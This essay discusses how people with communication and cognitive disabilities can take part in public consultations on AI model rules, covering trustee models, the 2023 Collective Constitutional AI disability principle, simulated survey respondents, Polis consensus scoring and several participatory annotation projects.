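Many liberal philosophers think a just society leaves each person free to form and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes a life worth living. That seems to leave the woman out, but Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argued in *Liberalism and Individually Scripted Ideas of the Good* (2007) that nobody forms such a conception entirely alone, and that a person with a severe cognitive disability can have one of her own with a trustee's help. The trustee looks for patterns in what she responds to, uses them to form an account of what is good for her, and revises it as she reacts. In a later article they compared the trustee to a prosthesis, such as an artificial leg, which does part of the work of walking although the person wearing it is still the one who walks.

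Eva Feder Kittay's daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities and does not speak. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay argued that theories of justice designed for independent adults leave out the fact that everybody depends on others for part of their life, and that somebody has to do the caring. For Kittay, Sesha has a claim to justice because she is, like everyone else, "some mother's child", whether or not she can form a conception of the good. Kittay thought a good carer needs what she called a transparent self, one that sees the other person's needs before its own. She has also urged philosophers who write about people like Sesha to get to know them first and to admit what they don't know.

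The obvious objection to Francis and Silvers is that the trustee's values replace the person's own. Unlike an artificial leg, a trustee has views about how the person should live. Suppose the woman grows calm whenever she hears church music. A devout trustee may conclude that worship is part of her good, while an atheist may conclude only that she likes organ music.

An organiser can test how serious this is by giving two trustees with opposed views the same year of notes and videos and asking them to work separately. The trustees would probably agree that she should hear the music often. But if asked whether an assistant should try to talk users out of their religion, each would probably give their own opinion. Their method therefore seems sound for the parts of life she responds to, but it fails for most of what an AI developer wants to know.

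The objection applies less to Kittay's position, because a mother who follows it doesn't need to claim that her daughter holds any opinion. She can say that a rule would harm her daughter and explain why, and the developer can treat this as evidence from somebody who knows her daughter well. She may still be wrong. For example, an exhausted mother may sincerely believe that a bedroom camera is good for her daughter when its main benefit is that the mother can sleep. The organiser should therefore record her statements under her own name, as testimony about her daughter's interests, and leave them out of the count of disabled people's answers.

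### The disability principle of 2023

A developer might say that none of this is necessary if the rest of the public already wishes disabled people well, and there is some evidence that it does. Participants in the 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked, in three of their statements, for AI to be accessible to people with disabilities or understanding of them. Huang and colleagues merged the three into one principle, under which the model should prefer the answer that is most understanding of disabled people and best adapted to their needs. It is number 14 of the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, which lists it among those without a close match in the company's own constitution of the time.

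Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. They tested both on BBQ, a set of questions that leave out information on purpose. For example, a model might be told about two job applicants, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and asked which is less competent. Nothing in the question indicates the answer, so picking the wheelchair user reflects a stereotype. The model trained on the public's constitution had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The paper shows these scores only in a bar chart.

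They suggest that the emphasis on accessibility may explain the larger drop. That is possible, but the two constitutions differed in dozens of other ways, and several of the public's principles were about fairness and impartiality. Training a third model on the public's constitution without principle 14 would have shown how much that principle contributed.

A low score on one test also doesn't guarantee good treatment elsewhere. *AccessEval* (2025) compared models' answers to neutral questions with their answers to questions that mentioned a disability. When the disability was a mobility impairment, the quality of the answers fell by over 42%. Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* (2026) reports on a study in which five popular AI models wrote about 25,000 stories, half of them about people with intellectual disabilities. The models tended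 to make those characters childlike, dependent and closely supervised, but also more inspiring.

The more basic problem is that expressing concern for a group is different from getting input from it. The test of authorship applies here too. The three statements could have read exactly the same if disabled people had wanted something quite different, such as an assistant that never adapts to a disability unless the user asks. The people who wrote the statements may have been disabled themselves, but nobody recorded whether they were. Huang and colleagues did not present the statements as input from disabled people, and said they wanted to avoid suggesting that their data "spoke for" particular demographic groups.

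A general principle, such as being understanding, also doesn't settle the difficult choices. An assistant following it might switch to very short words whenever a user writes in fragments. Only the users themselves can tell the developer that the woman with aphasia might be grateful for this, while the man with motor neurone disease, who writes in fragments to save his strength, would feel insulted.

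Other people's goodwill may be the best protection available to someone who has no reliable way to communicate yes or no. That protection can be worthwhile without counting as participation, just as laws that protect babies are useful even though babies had no part in passing them.

### Simulated respondents

Some researchers now use silicon sampling, in which a language model receives a description such as "a woman in her thirties with a university degree" and answers a questionnaire as that person. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) lists reaching hard-to-recruit groups among the method's typical uses, so an organiser with no disabled participants may well be tempted to use it.

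Simulating people's answers works for some purposes. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a project that simulated answers to 57 surveys about personal-care products and ranked the products by people's intention to buy them. The ranking was about 90% as reliable as one made by asking the same people again. But the paper also cites a review of 25 studies that had mixed results, and some of those studies found that the models misrepresented particular groups.

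Kumagae and Kaneko tested how well people simulated by language models cover the range of real people. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and found the distance within which 95% of real people had a simulated neighbor. They then divided this by the distance within which 95% had another real person as a neighbor. A ratio of 1 would mean that the simulated people cover the real ones as well as a fresh human sample would, and higher ratios mean worse coverage. On two American surveys, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. Drawing each answer independently at random from the real totals scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other. Larger models such as gpt-5.4 and gemini-3.1-pro did better, but none matched a standard statistical model fitted to the real answers. The comparison is a little unfair because the two statistical methods had access to those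 answers, but it still suggests that language models are worst at simulating people with unusual combinations of views.

Language models that simulate survey respondents are often less accurate for minorities. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two models on American survey data and found that adding personal details to the prompt brought no clear overall improvement and disproportionately distorted the answers of underrepresented subgroups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study from Singapore in which simulation was more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

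Only a few researchers have compared simulated disabled people with real ones. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, collected answers from 3,200 people, some speaking for their own group and some imitating another. Four models were prompted to answer as a person with impaired vision and describe life in America. In 18 of 24 comparisons, their answers resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the insiders' accounts. In the same role, GPT-4 produced an answer about immigration that mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. Those models date from 2023, but the explanation also applies to newer ones. Writers seldom mention their own identity, so much of the text that names a group comes from people outside it.

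In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked three models, also fairly old, to write social media posts as disabled people. Between 96% and 99.7% of the posts were positive. Of 1,250 real posts by disabled Reddit users, 53% were negative, and many were about pain, doctors, jobs and money. People may go to Reddit mainly when something is wrong, so the real posts probably overstate how unhappy disabled people are, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

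Models' judgments about disability can err in either direction. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), disabled people rated a set of ableist comments 7.2 for ableism on average, and non-disabled people rated them 6.2. Claude rated them 8.2 and Gemini 5.5. A developer who used a model as a stand-in for disabled people would therefore be too strict with Claude and too lax with Gemini.

Developers can try to correct stereotypes, but they need someone to tell them what is wrong. Wu and colleagues added a stereotype detector to a system that simulates people with Down syndrome. They wrote 30 example sentences for the stereotype category and had GPT-4 turn them into 500 more, so the detector's excellent score shows mainly that it recognises sentences like these. The ten people who judged the system were caregivers and professionals, and none took part as a person with Down syndrome.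 Wu and colleagues say they want to involve people with Down syndrome more closely in future.

Even this kind of checking is impossible for the woman with no reliable yes or no. Nobody in her position has written a post or filled in a questionnaire, so all the training data about such people comes from somebody else, and there are no real answers to compare with the simulated ones. Better models would produce more convincing answers, but there would still be no real answers to check them against. A future model could instead analyse years of video of her and identify patterns that her carers have missed. This might be very useful, but the model would then be acting as an observer or a trustee and would need the same checks.

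*NeuroDivSim* (2026), a tool for examining assumptions about how neurodivergent people use an interface, makes a sensible distinction. It uses a model to simulate a pattern of use that designers can inspect and edit, but rejects using simulation as "surrogate participation". An organiser could likewise use simulated respondents to find confusing questions before a survey starts. Adding their answers to the results, however, would make the survey look more inclusive without consulting any more disabled people.

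## Whether included answers change the result

Suppose a consultation includes ten people with communication disabilities. They understand the questions, and their answers are their own and comparable with everyone else's. All ten oppose a rule that most other participants like. According to the fifth premise, their opposition can affect the result, but whether it does depends on how the organiser counts the answers.

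### How votes became principles in 2023

Participants in the Collective Constitutional AI experiment voted on statements using Polis, an open-source program for large online consultations. Huang and colleagues used Polis to sort the participants into opinion groups, then scored each statement by its support in every group instead of simply keeping the most popular statements.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* defines these groups as sets of participants who tend to agree with each other. Polis places each person on a flat map, close to people who voted similarly, and then divides the map into clusters. It looks for at least two groups and, according to *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, at most five. It uses only the votes, so it has no information about who is disabled. In 2023 it found two groups.

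A statement's score, called group-aware consensus, multiplies the estimated share of people who agree in each group:

score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

A third group would add a third factor. Multiplying lowers the score of statements that one group dislikes. If everyone in group A agrees but only 20% of group B do, the score is 0.2. If 60% of each group agree, the score is 0.36, even though total support is the same in both cases if the groups are equal in size.

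Huang and colleagues then added statements in order of score, highest first, until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest-scoring statements they included scored about 0.723. Keeping the two constitutions similar in length made the training less risky, but it excluded statements with less support that a longer list would have included.

### Being outvoted or holding a veto

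Suppose two groups have 501 members each, and 90% of each group agrees with a statement. The table shows how the statement's score changes when some people oppose it. In the last three rows, the ten people form a third group, and support in the two large groups stays at 90%.

| Votes | Score | Above 0.723? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of both groups agree | 0.81 | Yes |
| Ten people in one group switch from agreeing to disagreeing | 0.79 | Yes |
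| 35 people in one group switch | 0.75 | Yes |
| 49 people in one group switch | 0.72 | No |
| The ten form their own group and nine agree | 0.73 | Yes |
| The ten form their own group and eight agree | 0.65 | No |
| The ten form their own group and one agrees | 0.08 | No |

The ten opponents barely lower the score when they are counted within a large group. Even 35 opponents, about the number of people in a panel of a thousand who would have some speech, language or communication need, could not block this statement. But if the ten are counted as a separate group, two of them can block a statement that 90% of the other 992 participants support.

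The veto would be a little weaker in practice, because a third group would lower the score of almost every statement and the organisers would have to accept lower scores to reach 95 ideas. A statement that two of the ten opposed might then be included, but one that nine opposed would still rank near the bottom, since the lowest score in the experiment was 0.04.

Whether the ten should have a veto depends on the rule. Suppose the rule is that an assistant should tidy up unclear messages before acting on them. Most people might like this because it corrects their typing mistakes, but the assistant could replace what the woman with aphasia meant with something more fluent. She knows about a danger that most voters have never faced. If the rule is about how an assistant discusses immigration, she has the same claim to be heard as any other voter, and no obvious claim to block the result.

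Polis would probably not have put the ten in a group of their own anyway. People who vote like everyone else on most statements and differ on two or three end up in the middle of the map. People with communication disabilities also disagree with one another. AAC users, for example, disagree over how much of a message should be written by software.

Having only a few AAC users on a panel causes a further problem because nobody votes on every statement. The 1,002 participants each cast an average of about 38 votes (38,252 in total), and there were 275 statements. If Polis had shown the statements at random, nearly half would have received no votes from a group of five AAC users. With ten, a typical statement would have received one or two of their votes, far too few to estimate what share of AAC users agree.

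The formula also gives a small group no way to get a statement included. Suppose all AAC users want voice assistants to wait longer before treating a pause as the end of an answer. In both large groups, 80% agree and the other 20% pass because they have never thought about it. Nobody disagrees, but the statement scores 0.64 and fails because a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. Counting AAC users as a third group with 100% support would leave the score at 0.64.

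A person has the most influence by writing a statement, because it can become a principle if moderators keep it and enough other people support it. The woman with aphasia can vote but would need help to write a statement, so she loses more influence than a count of votes would show.

In 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added the public's principle about disabled people, which began as a participant's sentence, to the constitution it used for its Claude 3 models. So public input changed the rules for a real product, although Anthropic was free to ignore it.

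### Weights, larger samples and separate panels

Organisers can give a small group more influence by counting its votes more heavily. In the example with two groups of 501, each of the ten opponents would have to count as six people to push the statement below the cut-off. It is hard to justify six rather than three or twenty, and if one of the ten misread the statement, that error would also count six times.

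Another option is to choose statements that represent minorities in proportion to their size. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) points out that a list of the most popular comments can leave 49% of participants unrepresented, and examines a standard called justified representation. Under this standard, if organisers choose 75 statements for 1,002 people and any 14 of those people all support the same statement, at least one of the 14 must support something on the list. A group of 35 who agreed would therefore qualify, but a group of ten would be too small. The guarantee is weak because a list that includes a widely supported statement such as "be honest" probably satisfies it already. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) lists five aims, including proportional representation and consensus, and concludes that no single selection method is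 best for all of them.

Oversampling means recruiting more people from a group than its share of the population. With five AAC users, an organiser learns almost nothing about AAC users in general. With 100, chosen at random, the margin of error on a yes/no question is about ten percentage points. But to keep the overall result representative, the organiser has to give each of the 100 one twentieth of the weight of any other respondent. If 30% of them support a rule that 90% of everyone else supports, overall support is 89.7%. The organiser knows about the disagreement, but the rule still passes unless the developer has promised to do something when the groups differ.

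The developer could make that promise concrete by asking a separate panel of people with communication disabilities to review every rule that affects how an assistant interprets, completes or speaks a user's words. It could give the panel a veto over those rules and leave the others to the general vote. People would argue about which rules the veto should cover, so the panel should be able to propose more, and the developer should publicly explain any refusal.

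Separate sessions also help because disabled people's needs can conflict. For *Designing for Collective Access*, Tang and Piper (2026) spent six months with a Californian non-profit that runs paddling programmes. The non-profit began with a small group of blind and partially sighted athletes and later opened to people with other disabilities. Texting worked better for the blind members, while other tools were better for organising the work. No tool suited everyone, so the organisation used several at once and its communication became fragmented. Needs could also conflict on a panel if one member needs long pauses to type and another loses track of the discussion during them.

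But a developer may end up consulting a separate panel only about accessibility, while other people decide everything else. To avoid this, the panel's members should also vote in the general consultation.

### Three projects that gave disabled people a distinct role

In 2026 researchers described three projects in which disabled people made decisions about an AI system or its data. The projects show different kinds of influence, though none was a consultation on how a general-purpose assistant should behave.

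Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, worked with two organisations in Kenya, one for people with impaired vision and one for people of short stature, and with one in the United States for people with dwarfism. Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, paid each organisation under a contract. One person from each organisation led the work for three days a week over three months, using a prototype called the Community Library Creator.

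The leaders first chose about ten pictures that represented their community well and explained why. They narrowed these down to a few themes, consulted members, and collected about 400 images with written descriptions. Finally, they each rated about 300 AI-generated pictures on a scale from one to five.

The consultations changed the libraries. At a workshop in Nairobi, members with impaired vision worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes. The project leader proposed asking rural members too, later met many blind farmers, and added farming as a theme. Each organisation also chose its own terms, so one library uses "people of short stature" and another uses "people with dwarfism".

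The organisations therefore had real control over what the data contained. Microsoft's researchers had designed the structure, which called for a similar number of images on each theme, though they did not enforce it strictly. Thieme and colleagues say that future work must show how best to use the libraries to improve AI models. None of the organisations represented people with speech or language impairments. Starting from pictures might suit the woman with aphasia, because the researchers had found that questions about a community's values were mentally demanding and produced abstract answers, but she would need help with the written descriptions.

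The second project did involve people with a speech impairment. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) developed guidelines for labelling recordings of stuttered speech that developers use to train speech recognition. Seven of the eight participants stutter, as does Wu. The sessions took place on video calls, with extra time, clear turn-taking and the option to use chat, gestures or a shared whiteboard.

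Tang and colleagues first compared two sets of labels for 2,621 short recordings. Trained annotators made the first set, and researchers who stutter then changed the labels on more than a quarter of the recordings. Many of the original labels marked ordinary speech, such as a long "um" from someone thinking, as stuttering. Two participants who stutter, and then two speech therapists, helped revise a draft of the guidelines. Four people who stutter also reviewed labels for their own recordings. One of the four, Tatianna, said that what sounded like repetition in one passage was a block, meaning that she was stuck on a word.

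Three annotators labelled each recording in the original dataset, and the majority label counted, so two annotators who do not stutter could outvote one who does. Wu proposed that one person label a recording and others then review it in turn, with the option of adding reviewers who know more about stuttering. This gives experience more influence than voting does, but the last reviewer has the final say. An organiser who copied the method would have to decide who goes last and keep the earlier labels so that disagreements stay visible.

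Stuttering does not impair language, so the project provides evidence about people who can discuss a guideline in detail if they have time. The participants are also experts on the project's subject, which is what is happening when they speak.

The third project, *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), is a test for answers from AI models that harm disabled people. Its three authors work at Microsoft. More than 100 disabled people took part in five one-hour online workshops, and a smaller group then helped define 12 kinds of harm. Contributors could veto any category they did not recognise as meaningful, even if it was easy to measure. One category they kept is "digital strain", which includes answers so long that they overload some users.

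Four annotators with experience of disability then judged 525 answers from three models, with two annotators for each answer. The pairs disagreed on 143 answers. A fifth person, who had experience of testing AI systems but not of living with a disability, settled these disagreements, judging 57 of the answers harmful and 86 safe.

That final step strongly affected the result. The annotators had agreed that about 67 answers were harmful. The rate of harm would have been 13% if the fifth person had judged every disputed answer safe, and 40% if they had judged every one harmful. The actual rate was 24%. Kim and colleagues say that the fifth person noticed fewer subtle harms than annotators with relevant experience did. So disabled people made the final decisions about the categories, but the fifth person made them for more than a quarter of the answers.

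The annotators had experience of mobility impairments, neurodiversity, mental health conditions and low vision. Kim and colleagues report no annotator with a speech or language impairment. They say the workshops covered all major types of disability but give no breakdown. They recruited through a network of disabled employees, which would not normally include people who cannot work because of aphasia.

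A larger study has a similar gap. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, recruited 110 disabled people to identify prejudiced wording in short stories. All had a university degree. They had to write explanations and corrections, and pass at least two of three attention checks. The recruitment platform had categories for vision, hearing, autism and intellectual or learning disabilities, among others, but none for speech or language. A developer who recruited this way could consult many disabled people without hearing from anyone like the woman with aphasia.

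### Does deliberation reward fluent speech?

Huang and colleagues suggest that future participants could discuss the statements before voting, which might produce more considered views. Many political theorists who support deliberative democracy would agree. They think a decision is more legitimate if the people affected have exchanged reasons for and against it, because a vote alone only counts the opinions people already had.

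Critics argue that deliberative discussions favour people who speak well. Iris Marion Young argued in 1996 that the usual norms of deliberation reward calm, assertive and orderly speech, and that greetings, stories and rhetoric should count too. *Making Disability Public in Deliberative Democracy* (Stacy Clifford, 2012) and *Disabled Lives in Deliberative Systems* (Afsoun Afsahi, 2020) extended the criticism to disability. A theory that requires participants to give intelligible reasons seems to exclude people who cannot do so, even though the decisions also apply to them.

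The man with motor neurone disease can give reasons as good as anyone's, and is at a disadvantage only because he types slowly. A chair could solve much of this by opening the discussion with an answer the man had prepared the day before. The woman with aphasia has a harder problem, because she finds it difficult both to follow and to join a discussion among fluent speakers.

Some theorists want to count non-verbal participation. Suppose a panel watches an assistant answer a doctor on behalf of a man who uses a speech device, and he turns the device off. The panel learns something that a written argument might not have conveyed. But someone still has to interpret what he did, because he may object to assistants speaking for people or only to the tone of that answer. The method also works best for things that happen in the room, and most views about political bias have no equivalent gesture.

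Another reply is that people can influence the decisive meeting without attending it. Afsahi's title refers to deliberative systems, the idea that a society deliberates in many connected places, including campaign groups, the press and parliaments. An organisation of AAC users could avoid the time pressure of a meeting by discussing a draft rule for two months at its members' own pace and then sending someone to present its position.

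Consulting an organisation also moves the problem of influence inside it, where the most fluent members may dominate. The workshop in Nairobi could easily have ended with a library that showed no rural life, because only people from the city were present. A developer should therefore ask the organisation how many members took part, how they communicated and what the minority thought.

### Juries, boards and a UN convention

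A citizens' jury is a small group, often of 12 to 25 people, that hears witnesses over several days and then makes recommendations. It gives people who communicate slowly more time than an online forum with one-minute turns, since jurors can prepare questions overnight. Self-advocacy groups run by people with learning disabilities have developed simple meeting tools that a jury could borrow, such as coloured cards that members use to stop the discussion or show that they have not understood. The chair has to make sure the group responds to the cards, or people will soon stop using them.

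England has long experience with a related format. People with learning disabilities advised on the government's 2001 white paper *Valuing People*, which told councils to set up local partnership boards to plan services. People with learning disabilities sat on these boards with relatives and officials. *Inclusion or Outcomes?* (2014), a study of the boards by Rachel Fyson and Liz Fox, described a tension between making meetings inclusive and making strategic decisions. If members spend the whole meeting making sure everybody can follow, the real decisions may be made elsewhere.

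A learning disability need not keep someone out of high-level decisions. Robert Martin, a New Zealander with a learning disability who had grown up in institutions, took part in the negotiations on the UN disability convention. In 2016 he became the first person with a learning disability elected to the committee that monitors it. Hundreds of people negotiated the convention, so nobody can say exactly how he changed its wording. He was also an experienced campaigner who could speak in public, so his career is weak evidence about people who use picture boards.

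### Small panels and tokenism

The strongest practical objection is that an AI developer could pay for cards, supporters and long sessions, publish photographs of the panel, and change nothing. Arnstein called this kind of consultation tokenism. It would be worse than a useless online survey in that it takes more effort from participants. Someone who types two words a minute may use up a week of limited energy writing a few pages. The developer could also use the panel to suggest that disabled people had approved its rules, which might make it harder for some of them to campaign against those rules.

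There is a case for starting small, because nobody yet knows how well adapted methods work for questions about AI behaviour. If a developer gave a large panel binding power now, it might act on answers that reflect badly chosen pictures or the views of supporters. A trial with ten people would take about 60 hours of staff time, or six hours per person, plus preparation. It could show which questions people understand and whether their answers stay the same when someone else helps them.

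A small panel can still have power. Ten people could have the final say on one setting, such as how long a voice assistant waits during a pause, or whether it may complete a user's sentence without asking. The developer would have to commit to following the panel's decision before the first session, since otherwise it could wait to see whether it liked the answer. It could reserve a narrow exception, for example if the panel's choice turned out to be unsafe, but it would have to explain any use of that exception to the panel in a form every member can understand.

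For wider rules, the developer could promise to respond to recommendations, but not to follow them. It would publish each recommendation within a fixed time, say what it had changed, and explain any rejections. This is weaker than a veto, because a developer can always find reasons to reject a recommendation. Still, outsiders could count how many it accepted and compare that with its record on other panels' recommendations.

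A developer that will not promise even a reply can still run the trial honestly as research on methods. It should then pay participants as testers, tell them before they agree to take part that their answers will not affect the rules, and leave the word "representation" out of its announcement.
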